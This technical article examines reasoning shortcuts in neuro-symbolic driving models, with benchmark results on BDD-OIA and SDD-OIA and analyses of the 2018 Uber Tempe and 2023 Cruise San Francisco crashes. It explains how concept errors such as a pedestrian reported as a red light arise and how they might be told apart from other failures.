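Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, trained DeepProbLog to add handwritten digits, first on four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8) and then on sums of odd digits. The four even sums do not determine the digits, because a network can read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 and still get 6, 10, 10 and 12. If it reads the odd digits correctly, it also gets every sum of two odd digits right, but it gets every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong because each even digit is off by one. For example, it reads 2 + 3 as 3 + 3. Without annotated digits to learn from, the network's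 accuracy was around 10% on a test set with unseen combinations of this kind.

The same misreading produces a wrong answer under a new rule, even when the combination of digits is not new. The network reads 2 and 8 as 3 and 7, so the sum is still 10, but the product is 21 instead of 16.

### Ordinary driving

Ordinary cars, like ambulances, treat a pedestrian and a red light differently once the decision involves more than "stop". The cases below come from reasoning about what a car would do, not from experiments.

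A car should stop at the line for a red light, but short of the person for a pedestrian, wherever that person is. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), a paper on driving models that write out their reasoning, contains a sample answer in which the distance to a red light determines the braking. The car starts at 4.3 metres per second, 11.6 metres from the light's stopping point. The answer gives a deceleration for each half second up to 2.5 seconds, and after that only the distance to the light. The planned path ends after about 10.6 metres, roughly a metre short of the stopping point. The sample contains no error. But if the reason for stopping were really a person 8 metres ahead, misreported as a red light, and the software measured the distance to the stop line, the same plan would carry the car past the point where the person stands. If the software instead measured the distance to the object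 that caused the report, the car would stop in time despite the wrong name.

The reason for stopping also determines when to drive on. A driver who has stopped for a red light waits for green, and a driver who has stopped for a pedestrian waits until the person has left. At a crossing without traffic lights, a car that recorded the pedestrian as a red light might wait for a green light that never comes. The car could also start too early at a junction where the light turns green while someone is still crossing. The network would correctly report a green light, but it would also report a red light because of the pedestrian. Bortolotti and colleagues note that the concepts in their driving tasks include pairs that exclude each other, such as green and red traffic lights. If software resolved the contradiction in favour of green, it would discard the only report that kept the car from driving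 at the person.

When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, every car gets the same exception as the ambulance. It can ignore the light but must still stop for pedestrians, so the 27 maps divide into the same groups of 4, 8 and 15. But the officer is also a person in the road. A correctly grounded network classifies him as a pedestrian, so a car with only the two concepts would stay stopped. Even when both concepts are grounded correctly, the written rule needs a third for people who direct traffic.

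Training would discourage such a confusion if the labels recorded where the car should stop and when it should move off, and the rule derived both from the concepts. The danger arises when the labels contain only "stop" and someone later attaches a more detailed rule to the concepts, which is a realistic way to reuse a research model. A deployed car's planner normally also receives each object's position and motion, so it might leave enough room for a person even if the person were put in the wrong category. The experiments on still images do not measure how much a planner relies on the category.

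### New concepts on top of old errors

Further training can also change a network's concepts and spread an old error to a new one. In an example from the overview, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights is trained further on a task whose rule also requires a stop at stop signs. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, since the label "stop" is correct either way.

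The slopes from the previous section indicate when this could happen. Suppose an image of a stop sign already raises the red-light report to 0.3, because both are red, while the new stop-sign report starts at 0.05. The label "stop" then pushes up the score behind the red-light report six times as hard as the score behind the stop-sign report, so the old confusion makes the new one easier. The new confusion is not inevitable, because if the stop-sign report starts near 0.5, as an untrained output may, most of the push goes to that report.

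A network that reports the old concepts, pedestrians and red lights, correctly in every scene without a stop sign can still report the wrong concepts when a stop sign is present. There are four scenes with a stop sign, and in each one any of the seven concept combinations that mean "stop" fits the label. The labels therefore allow 7⁴ = 2,401 maps from these scenes to concepts, only one of which is correct.

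Confusing stop signs with red lights can change what an ordinary car does. Drivers stop at a stop sign, check the road and go on, but at a red light they wait for it to change. A car with a separate rule for each could wait indefinitely at a stop sign that it identifies as a red light. It could also stop at a red light that it identifies as a stop sign, then drive through it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* tested the effect of later training by taking a model through five tasks in sequence, each with two new colours and two new shapes. For each rendered scene of two objects, the model had to decide whether they shared a colour, a shape, both or neither. In a simplified version, the first task has grey and red objects, and the model may learn both colours correctly. When green and blue objects follow, it can reuse the same two colour names and still answer every question about matching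 colours correctly, because no scene mixes old and new colours. If grey and green share a name, the model will wrongly judge that they match when a later scene contains both.

Without concept annotations, accuracy on unseen combinations in this task was around 25%, which is what guessing would achieve if the four answers were equally common. Replaying stored examples from earlier tasks did not solve the problem. Marconato and colleagues found that even with some annotated concepts, the model learned good concepts in one task and corrupted them while fitting the next, because replay protected the old answers but not the old concepts. Their own method also replays the earlier concept predictions. They stress that this is worthwhile only if those predictions were right, because otherwise the method preserves the error.

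These experiments used digits and simple rendered objects, so their percentages do not transfer to road scenes. But the experiments are relevant to updating driving software, because a developer who adds a concept and then retests only the old decisions could miss a change in what the old concepts respond to.

### False explanations

A wrong concept can also mislead people even when the car behaves correctly. The car in the opening example stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. Readable reasons are one of the main attractions of a written rule, and here the reason is false even though every step from the reported concepts to the decision is correct. A more detailed explanation would not help if it drew on the same report. The sample answer in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* lists the distance to the light at every half second and ends with "Responding to red traffic light." If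 the object were really a pedestrian, the listed distances would only make the false explanation more convincing.

Suppose a car brakes hard on a road without traffic lights and the vehicle behind runs into it. The car's log contains a red light and no pedestrian. If video survives, an investigator may see the person in the road and recognise the mistake, but with the log alone, they would naturally conclude that the car braked for nothing. Where a red light and a pedestrian are both in view, even the video may not help, because the "red light" entry is true and the pedestrian's absence from the log is easy to overlook.

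The false explanation can then lead to a harmful repair. Engineers who believe that the car hallucinates red lights might add a filter that discards any red-light report where the map shows no traffic light. The filter would end the complaint about needless braking, but it would also remove the only report that made the car stop for pedestrians on such roads. The engineers could instead correct the error by returning the image to the training set with the label "stop" and an annotation that no red light is present. "Pedestrian" would then be the only report left that fits the simple stop rule.

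## What experiments on driving scenes found

Counting shows which wrong concepts could survive training, but not whether a network trained on road images learns any of them. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset with four actions and 21 concepts. Later groups repeated the test with other models and with rendered scenes.

### The 2023 test on real images

Marconato and colleagues chose DeepProbLog for the driving data because it was the only one of the three methods they studied that guarantees every decision obeys the rule. A small five-layer network computed the concepts from the 2,048 numbers that the pre-trained layers produced for each image. The researchers trained each version of the model ten times and scored it on the test images.

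The table gives the average F1 score over the four actions and the average over the 21 concepts, each with its standard deviation over the ten runs. F1 scores are shown on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. For one concept, precision is the share of the network's reports that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the network reports.

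| Model | Action score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DeepProbLog with concept supervision | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Extractor trained on concepts only, rule added afterwards | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

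The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all values of a concept about equally often. CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura, learns the annotated concepts along with some unnamed ones. It then predicts the actions with a learned linear layer instead of a written rule.

Trained on action labels alone, DeepProbLog chose actions about as well as any model in the table but had by far the lowest concept score. Concept supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by 3. The entropy penalty closed less than half of the gap in concept scores.

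The standard deviations show that the action score barely moved across the ten runs, while the concept score varied by several points. This fits the theory that the action labels do not determine the concepts, so each run can settle on a different solution. For their rule, Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ perfect maps for the forward and stop concepts and 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ for each turning direction, or about 10⁹⁰³ combinations in all. They also chose the training settings by the action score on the validation images, so the selection did not favour good concepts either.

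At an action score of 71, some of the concept errors must be ordinary recognition errors, but these don't explain the gap. The same kind of network, given the same input numbers, scored 60 on concepts when it was trained with concept annotations, so the input contained the information, but training on action labels didn't teach the network to extract it.

Marconato and colleagues also used confusion matrices to compare true and predicted concepts on the training images. Each row stands for a true combination of the concepts belonging to one action, and each column for a predicted combination. A perfect network would have entries only on the diagonal. For certain actions, the model trained on action labels predicted the same combination regardless of the true one. With concept supervision, the predictions moved much closer to the diagonal, except for left turns.

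### Why concept supervision stops near 60

The left turns failed because the annotations were poor. In many images, workers had marked the left turn as permissible but had not marked any of the concepts that the rule requires for it. A network that copies these concept annotations cannot derive the left turn, so it cannot match both them and the action labels. This conflict probably explains part of the drop in action score caused by concept supervision. In the published counts, the six right-turn concepts together occur about ten times as often as the six left-turn concepts, which is implausible for real streets and suggests either careless marking or an error in the table.

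The problem extends beyond left turns. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* describes the human explanations in BDD-OIA as often vague or inaccurate, and shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. A network that correctly reports no green light in that image is marked wrong.

Several other things could hold the score down. Some concepts have fewer than 200 positive examples. When two obstacles are visible, the pixels give little indication of which one a worker took as the reason for stopping. The 2,048 input numbers may also lack details such as the colour of a distant lamp. The averages don't show how much each of these contributes.

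So this network can reach a score of about 60 on this dataset with every training image annotated, which makes 60 a fairer comparison for the 39.4 than 100. The score measures agreement with BDD-OIA's annotations, so a supervised score of 60 is weak evidence of how well a modern detector recognises pedestrians.

The labels fit a simplified stop rule much better. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reduces BDD-OIA to six concepts and a single decision, stop or go. When applied to the annotated concepts, the rule gave the released stop label in 97.1% of cases. In the other 2.9%, a network that reproduced the annotations perfectly would still get the decision wrong. The exact counts rely on the assumption that concepts fully determine the action, which fails in these cases.

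The same work compared the network's raw concept reports with reports that the symbolic layer had adjusted using the decision. On real driving data, the two sets of reports scored almost the same for nearly all models, because under the stop rule one stop-or-go decision "barely constrains the six concepts".

### Complete data and the parity test

The three-bit parity task from the 2023 paper suggests that a larger or better balanced dataset would not fix the concepts. All 90 near-optimal models, 30 for each method, learned wrong bits from complete data, even though the network received the true bits as its input and only had to pass them on. When Marconato and colleagues made the network compute each bit separately, no model learned wrong bits.

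That success also depended on the separated model using the same small function for all three bits. If that function flips every bit, it changes whether the count of ones is even or odd, so its answers contradict the labels. Bortolotti and colleagues later ran a parity task with four bits, each shown as a handwritten 0 or 1, and gave each bit its own network. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits. With separate networks, flipping any two bits leaves the parity unchanged, and the models were no more likely to learn the correct reading than the flipped one.

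In a car, the parts that report pedestrians and red lights also differ from each other, so they don't have the advantage of sharing one function. The simple stop rule is easier than parity in another way, because only the correct map fits when the data is complete and the reports are fully separate. The parity tests therefore prove that complete data can be insufficient, but they don't provide a failure rate for driving.

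### Rendered traffic scenes

With real images, researchers cannot change the rule or choose which objects appear together. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore built SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA with the same actions and concepts, for their benchmark suite rsbench. The generator first draws the permissible actions, with all actions equally common, and then draws concepts that lead to them. Next it picks specific objects that fit the concepts, places them on a grid around a crossroads, and renders the view from the car with the 3D program Blender. It places everything so that the camera can see each concept and the concepts determine the actions, two conditions that real road images do not always meet.

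Bortolotti and colleagues trained five models on 6,820 of these images, with ten random seeds each. Two of them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, use the written rule. The third, a concept bottleneck model, predicts the concepts and derives the actions with a learned linear layer. It was the only model given concept annotations, about 700 examples covering nine concepts, including "person" and "red light". The other two were an ordinary neural network and a small network on top of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. Neither has named concepts, so the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict concepts from their hidden layers.

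They then scored the actions again under the ambulance's emergency rule. The table shows their results on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| CLIP with a small network | 90 | 43 | 81 |

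As on BDD-OIA, both rule-based models chose actions fairly well from poorly predicted concepts, this time on clean images with exact annotations. Bad annotations therefore cannot fully explain the real-image results. DeepProbLog also used very few concept combinations, on average about one in seven of those that appeared in either the true or the reported concepts.

The concept scores are even weaker than they look. In one variant of the test on the ordinary network, the concept readings hardly changed from image to image, yet they scored 42 and got 74% of the individual yes-or-no answers right. A model can therefore score in the low forties on these scenes with almost no information about the image, and DeepProbLog's 49 is only a little higher. For the ordinary network and CLIP, the low scores may be partly due to how the concepts were read. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that the linear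 classifiers used for this can miss a concept that the network represents in a form they cannot separate.

The results for the emergency rule are harder to interpret. All five action scores fell, but the model with the best concepts scored lowest, at 45, and the one with the worst concepts scored highest, at 81. Only the first two models contain a written rule that researchers can replace. The others presumably kept applying what they had learned under the old rule, and if CLIP scored 81 that way, many correct actions must be the same under both rules. The ordinary network's 46-point drop may come as much from lacking the new rule as from wrong concepts.

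Wrong concepts are a more natural explanation for the drops in DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which lost 18 and 10 points. Bortolotti and colleagues did not include a control using the same models with fully annotated concepts, which would have helped show whether their scores held up when the rule changed. They also give no concept scores for the emergency scenes.

The emergency test may have changed the scenes as well as the rule. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) uses a version of SDD-OIA with as many images in each part as the version used in that test, including 1,000 out of distribution, which it describes as having combinations of actions held out from training. The emergency test may have used the same images.

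### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem on driving images. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a model that predicts concepts step by step, so that one prediction can depend on another, which ordinary DeepProbLog does not allow. Over ten runs on BDD-OIA, it scored 61.7 on actions and 18.5 on concepts. In the same comparison, DeepProbLog scored 63.7 and 10.4, and BEARS, an ensemble of DeepProbLog models, scored 60.8 and 19.3. Both alternatives nearly doubled DeepProbLog's concept score, but their scores were still very low. The diffusion model's gain in concept accuracy was about eight points on BDD-OIA, much smaller than on the digit task MNIST-Half, where accuracy rose from 43% to 79%.

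These figures cannot be ranked together with those from 2023, because DeepProbLog trained on action labels had a concept score of 39.4 then and 10.4 in the later comparison, a difference larger than the effect of most remedies. The cause is unclear, but the two comparisons may have averaged the scores differently. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of images and the network never reports it. The concept scores 0 if only the F1 for "yes" counts, but about 50 if the score averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". With many rare concepts, that choice alone could change the overall score by tens of points.

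Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compare each image with a few annotated examples of every concept, called prototypes. They claim that this method learns concepts significantly better on BDD-OIA. Their most striking gains were on synthetic tasks, where one annotated example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 on a digit task and from 25 to 94 on patterns of coloured shapes. Their theoretical argument assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This is plausible for digits but less so for "obstacle", which in BDD-OIA can be almost anything in the lane.

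Large pre-trained models start with far more visual knowledge, but they do not automatically get the concepts right. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on SDD-OIA. One model's concept accuracy was 0% at first. After training on concept annotations, it reached 37.3% on ordinary test images and 31.9% on the held-out action combinations. The initial 0% suggests that an image counts as correct only if every concept is right. If so, and if errors are independent, 37% would mean that the model got about 95% of the individual concepts right.

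The action scores in that work are also all-or-nothing, since an image counts as correct only if all four actions are right. Prism, one of the methods compared, got all four right for 15.6% of the ordinary test images and 17.1% of the held-out ones. A model that got each action right 80% of the time, independently, would score only 41% on this measure, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the F1 scores above.

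Another experiment in the same work shows how random errors differ from systematic ones. When the researchers randomly corrupted the concepts before passing them to the rule, the actions got worse as the concepts did, so random errors show up in the action score. But in the BDD-OIA experiment, training had shaped the errors to fit the rule, and the model with the worst concepts had one of the best action scores.

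In the 2023 comparison of neuro-symbolic predictors and related concept models on BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog with the entropy penalty had the highest action score (72.1), and CBM-AUC with concept annotations had the highest concept score (62.1). The best concept score without annotations was 48.1. The prototype models may have exceeded some of these scores, but there is no reliable current record until someone scores old and new models with the same formula.

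### Pedestrians reported as red lights

None of these averages shows that a network reports pedestrians as red lights. Bortolotti and colleagues call this a common shortcut on BDD-OIA and cite the 2023 paper for it. That paper uses the confusion to illustrate what the rule permits, and its confusion matrices compare whole combinations of concepts rather than individual ones such as "person" and "red light". The worked example in the overview by Marconato and colleagues is also constructed. The published matrices for rsbench are for digits. No study appears to have published how often networks report each concept as another in driving scenes.

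The collapsed matrices come closest to showing a confusion between pedestrians and red lights. If the stop concepts were among those that collapsed to a single combination, a lone pedestrian and a lone red light produced the same report, but that report could just as well have been "car" or "traffic sign".

An average over 21 concepts cannot show whether a car recognises pedestrians, because each concept contributes at most 100 / 21, or about 4.8 points. A network could score 95 without ever recognising a person, or 40 with a perfect "person" report if it fails on lanes and turn signals. The score for the "person" concept is more useful for that purpose than the average.

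In principle, one could measure the confusion directly by simply counting how often the network predicts a red light in test images that contain a person but no red light. BDD-OIA has few such images. If its 163 "person" examples are spread evenly over the data, about 33 are in the test set, and some of those will also contain a red light. The SDD-OIA generator could render thousands of suitable scenes, so the lack of a table with these counts is surprising.

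The tests also score each image separately. In a car, combining successive frames can compensate when a detector occasionally misses a person. It would help much less against a grounding error, because a network that mistakes people for red lights will probably do so in every frame. How often that happens in video is unknown.

None of these models drove a vehicle, even in simulation. The F1 score counts unnecessary stops and failures to stop as errors, without regard to speed, distance or whether anyone would have been hit. A model with an action score near 71 would be unfit to drive regardless of what its concepts meant, so the experiments are better evidence of how training on action labels affects concepts than of how a finished car behaves.

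The 2023 experiment is relevant to a design that a developer might use, in which a detector trained on annotated objects feeds a small network that learns from actions. The concepts still went wrong in the small network, so good detection did not prevent errors in the named concepts. None of these experiments tested a production system without that network, where the detector's own "pedestrian" output goes straight to the stop rule.

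## Other category errors, and what road incidents show

A developer of production cars could object that reasoning shortcuts are an artefact of research models, because commercial detectors learn from annotated objects.

### What object annotations rule out

The objection is largely right for reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Marconato and colleagues limit the problem to models whose concepts are not supervised directly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that full concept supervision leaves only the correct concept map. For the simple stop rule with complete data, annotating both concepts reduces the number of maps that fit from 27 to one.

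However, annotations constrain only the network's reports for scenes in the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the annotations fix the reports for the other three scenes but leave four possible reports for that one. This cuts the 36 maps counted earlier to four. In one of the four, the network reports neither object and the car drives on.

The objection also assumes that the annotations are correct and remain in use. Some researchers replace human annotation with labels from large pre-trained models, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that such labels can pass on the labelling model's biases and reintroduce shortcuts. Later training can also undo the protection that annotations give. If engineers fine-tune a detector through driving decisions without the annotated objects, training does not penalise a drift from "pedestrian" towards "red light"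 as long as the car stops. Continuing to train on the annotated objects as well would restore the penalty.

Even a detector with no reasoning shortcut can cause a wrong stop decision. It may rely on a correlated cue, lack a category that the rule needs, pass on hidden information, or miss an object at random. These failures can look alike in a car's log, but they need different repairs.

### Correlated cues

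A correlated cue is something that often appears with an object in the training images but is not part of it. A detector that relies on the cue matches the annotations in training but fails when the cue appears without the object or the object appears without the cue.

Suppose a traffic light is so far away that its lamp covers only a few pixels. The annotators know from later frames that it was red, so they mark "red light". The people crossing in front of the car are much larger in the image, and they usually cross when the cars have a red light. The detector could learn to report a red light whenever people cross. On a street without traffic lights, it would then report a pedestrian as a red light. This is the same mistake as in the opening example, here made by a detector that learned from annotated lights. The case is hypothetical, but it shows that the mistake alone does not identify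 its cause.

More images of people crossing where there is no traffic light would separate the two causes. These images are annotated "no red light", so training on them penalises a detector that treats people crossing as a sign of a red light. For a model trained only on action labels, the same images would be labelled "stop", so its shortcut would still fit them.

This detector might do little harm, because it also has a "pedestrian" report with its own annotations. If that report is right, even the ambulance in emergency mode stops. A "pedestrian" report that depends on the painted stripes of a crossing is more dangerous, since it would fail for a person crossing anywhere else. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that relying on such cues can lead to a reasoning shortcut, but that such shortcuts can also arise without misleading cues.

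### Missing categories

A decision can be wrong even when every report is correct, because the category scheme has no concept for a distinction that the rule needs. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. A car whose only relevant concept is "school bus" has to stop for every school bus or for none.

Such a scheme breaks the assumption, in the theory of reasoning shortcuts, that the true concepts determine the action. Adding a concept fixes this but can introduce new shortcuts. With the concepts "school bus" and "signals active", one combination means stop and three mean go, so training on action labels alone would again leave 27 maps. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which too few concepts can make the labels ambiguous and many fine-grained ones may increase the number of shortcuts.

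A person pushing a bicycle is a harder case because the correct label depends on the annotation guide. Suppose the categories are vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other, and the detector reports a bicyclist. The report is wrong if the guide defines a pedestrian as anyone on foot. If the guide puts anyone with a bicycle under "bicyclist", the report is right, but the rule receives the same label for someone walking a bicycle across the road as for someone riding along it.

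### Leakage

A reported concept leaks when its value carries information about the image beyond whether the concept holds, and a later stage uses that information. For instance, a network might output 0.90 for "red light" when the junction is empty and 0.97 when someone is standing in the road. If the light is red, both values round to a correct yes, so the concept could still have a perfect F1 score.

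A learned second stage could detect the difference and brake harder at 0.97. The car would then react to the person while its log recorded only the red light as the reason. If an engineer replaced the report with a plain "yes", the extra braking would disappear, even though the concept had not changed.

A written rule limits the effect of this hidden information, because it gives a concept the same role whatever else the concept's number encodes. With the pedestrian report at zero, the stop probability rises from 0.90 to 0.97. The ambulance's emergency rule removes the red-light report from the calculation, along with the information hidden in it.

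Rounding every report to yes or no prevents leakage through the exact value, but other kinds of leakage remain possible. Suppose the network also reports "solid line on the left" whenever a person is in the road, and a learned second stage treats that combination as a reason to brake. Rounding doesn't remove this information. This case is both leakage and a grounding error, because the line report no longer responds only to lines. The earlier case, with 0.90 and 0.97, was leakage without a grounding error, because the report was right every time.

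### Random misses

A random miss does not recur predictably. The detector misses a person in one frame because of noise or an awkward pose, and detects the same person in the next.

The share of pedestrians a detector finds per frame does not show whether its misses are random or systematic. Two detectors could each find 90% of pedestrians in any single frame. If the first misses people independently from frame to frame, it misses a given person three times in a row with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the second always misses the same tenth of people, such as those in dark coats at night, it misses one person in ten in all three frames.

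In practice the two kinds of error overlap, because successive frames show the same coat in the same light. A single miss of a person in a dark coat could be either kind. If the detector reliably misses such people, the error is a grounding error, because its "pedestrian" report doesn't cover all pedestrians. The training set may simply have had few people in dark coats, in which case more annotated examples would help.

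The table lists observations that would point to each kind of error.

| Error | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning shortcut | On training images, the action is right and the reported concept is wrong |
| Correlated cue | The report follows the cue when cue and object appear separately |
| Missing category | Two scenes with identical, correct reports require different actions |
| Leakage | Rounding correct reports to yes or no changes what the car does |
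| Random miss | A repeated or slightly altered frame gives the right report |

The first observation is sufficient only when the model fits its action labels well.

### When the rule is learned too

All of this assumes that the written rule is correct. Many research models learn the rule as well as the perception, and Bortolotti and colleagues show that both can then be wrong and still fit the training labels together, which they call a joint reasoning shortcut.

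In one example, a model sees pairs of handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first, instead of identifying the digits and adding them. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for every training pair, so nothing in the training data rules out this method. For an even digit followed by an odd one, however, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

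For the stop decision, learning the rule along with the concepts raises the number of reasoning shortcuts from 26 to 208. Two concepts allow 16 possible rules, since each of the four combinations can mean stop or go. A rule with s stop combinations gives the correct action for s³ × (4 − s) concept maps, because three of the true scenes need "stop" and one needs "go". Over all 16 rules, this gives 12 + 96 + 108 = 216 pairs of map and rule that always act correctly. The learned concepts have no names at first, so a consistent swap or negation is harmless if the rule reverses it. This accounts for eight of the pairs, and the other 208 are joint reasoning shortcuts. In one of them, the first concept means "something to stop for", the second is never reported, and the rule uses only the first.

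For cars with well-trained detectors, the most relevant result comes from a version of the digit task in which the researchers annotated every concept but left the model to learn its rule from the answers. Correct concepts helped but did not guarantee a correct rule. The model's F1 score was 97 on the kinds of pairs seen in training and 40 on even-odd pairs. The even-odd score was 1 without any annotations, and 97 when the researchers annotated every concept and also trained the rule directly on the true digits.

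One reason, according to Bortolotti and colleagues, is that a learned rule can use either of two concepts that usually occur together. In another constructed example, most training clips with a red light also show a car already stopped ahead. A learned planner could brake for the stopped car and ignore the light. When it is first in line, it might drive through a red light that its detector reports correctly. A written rule that makes the red light a reason to stop would prevent this error.

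The same researchers ran a brief check on BDD-OIA. A concept bottleneck model that learned its own rule scored 62 on actions and 43 on concepts, and DeepProbLog with the written rule scored 69 and 44. When they fed the annotated concepts into the learned rule, its action score fell to 42, so the rule did not work well with the true concepts. These were small research models, and the experiment does not show how often a production planner learns the wrong rule.

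### What an incident record can show

To establish that a road incident was a reasoning shortcut, investigators would have to show, beyond a wrong category in the log, that driving decisions had shaped the concept in training and that the network had made the same mistake on training scenes where the action was correct. Nobody has established this for any of the three cases below, all of which involve a wrong or missing report.

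Incident records are also a poor place to look for shortcuts. Investigators study cars that did the wrong thing, so they do not investigate a car that stops for a pedestrian but records a red light. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that deployed cars are free of shortcuts. The records are more useful for distinguishing a false report from a bad rule.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's classifications, and the table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental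 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Reported category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
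| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The system sensed her for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software used the category to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

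Each change of category also erased her tracking history, so the software treated her as a new object and could not detect that she had been moving steadily across the road. When two readings in a row gave the same category, the software had some history again, but it combined that history with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane.

A correct classification would not have fully solved the problem, because the design also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it classified them continuously as pedestrians. One passage in the NTSB report attributes the missing "pedestrian" classification to the lack of a crosswalk, which would suggest that the classifier relied on crosswalks as a correlated cue. According to the report's later analysis, the system could identify pedestrians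 but could not anticipate that they would cross mid-block. That places the dependence on crosswalks in the path prediction, which fits the described design better.

None of the classifications was right in 5.6 seconds, so they do not look like random misses. The category also kept changing, so the classifier was not consistently mistaking her for the same thing. The developers' categories may not have covered a person walking a bicycle, or the classifier may have failed to recognise a category that did. It is not clear which from NTSB's account of the classifier.

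The braking rule caused a further delay. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, meaning that it could not avoid a collision without braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits after one second, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, rather than brake fully to soften the impact. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at about 39 mph.

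By then it was too late to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² from 43 mph takes about 27 metres, and the car had roughly 22 metres left when it recognised the emergency. It would also have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, because the software limited how fast braking could build up. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash, raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its category changed. Uber reran the sensor data through its September 2018 software and said the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software had changed in so many ways that the result does not show which change made the difference.

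NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors were Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, weak state oversight, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its system, including its failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. The wrong category was one factor, along with the rules for path prediction and braking, and NTSB's findings do not include a reasoning shortcut.

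### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

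The car classified the woman correctly for much of the sequence before the impact. It had been tracking her for half a minute when she walked across its lane, and it accelerated by about 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane. Its learned prediction was that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California rule that drivers must slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car had the right category, so the problem was in prediction and planning.

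After the Nissan hit her, the car lost track of her two seconds before hitting her itself. It still occasionally classified her as a pedestrian, for the last time 0.3 seconds before impact. Braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command about half a second later. It sent the command in response to an unclassified object occupying the road ahead, not to a pedestrian. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because the car can still brake for a person it has stopped classifying as a pedestrian.

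A second classification error followed the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the collision detection software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software classified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

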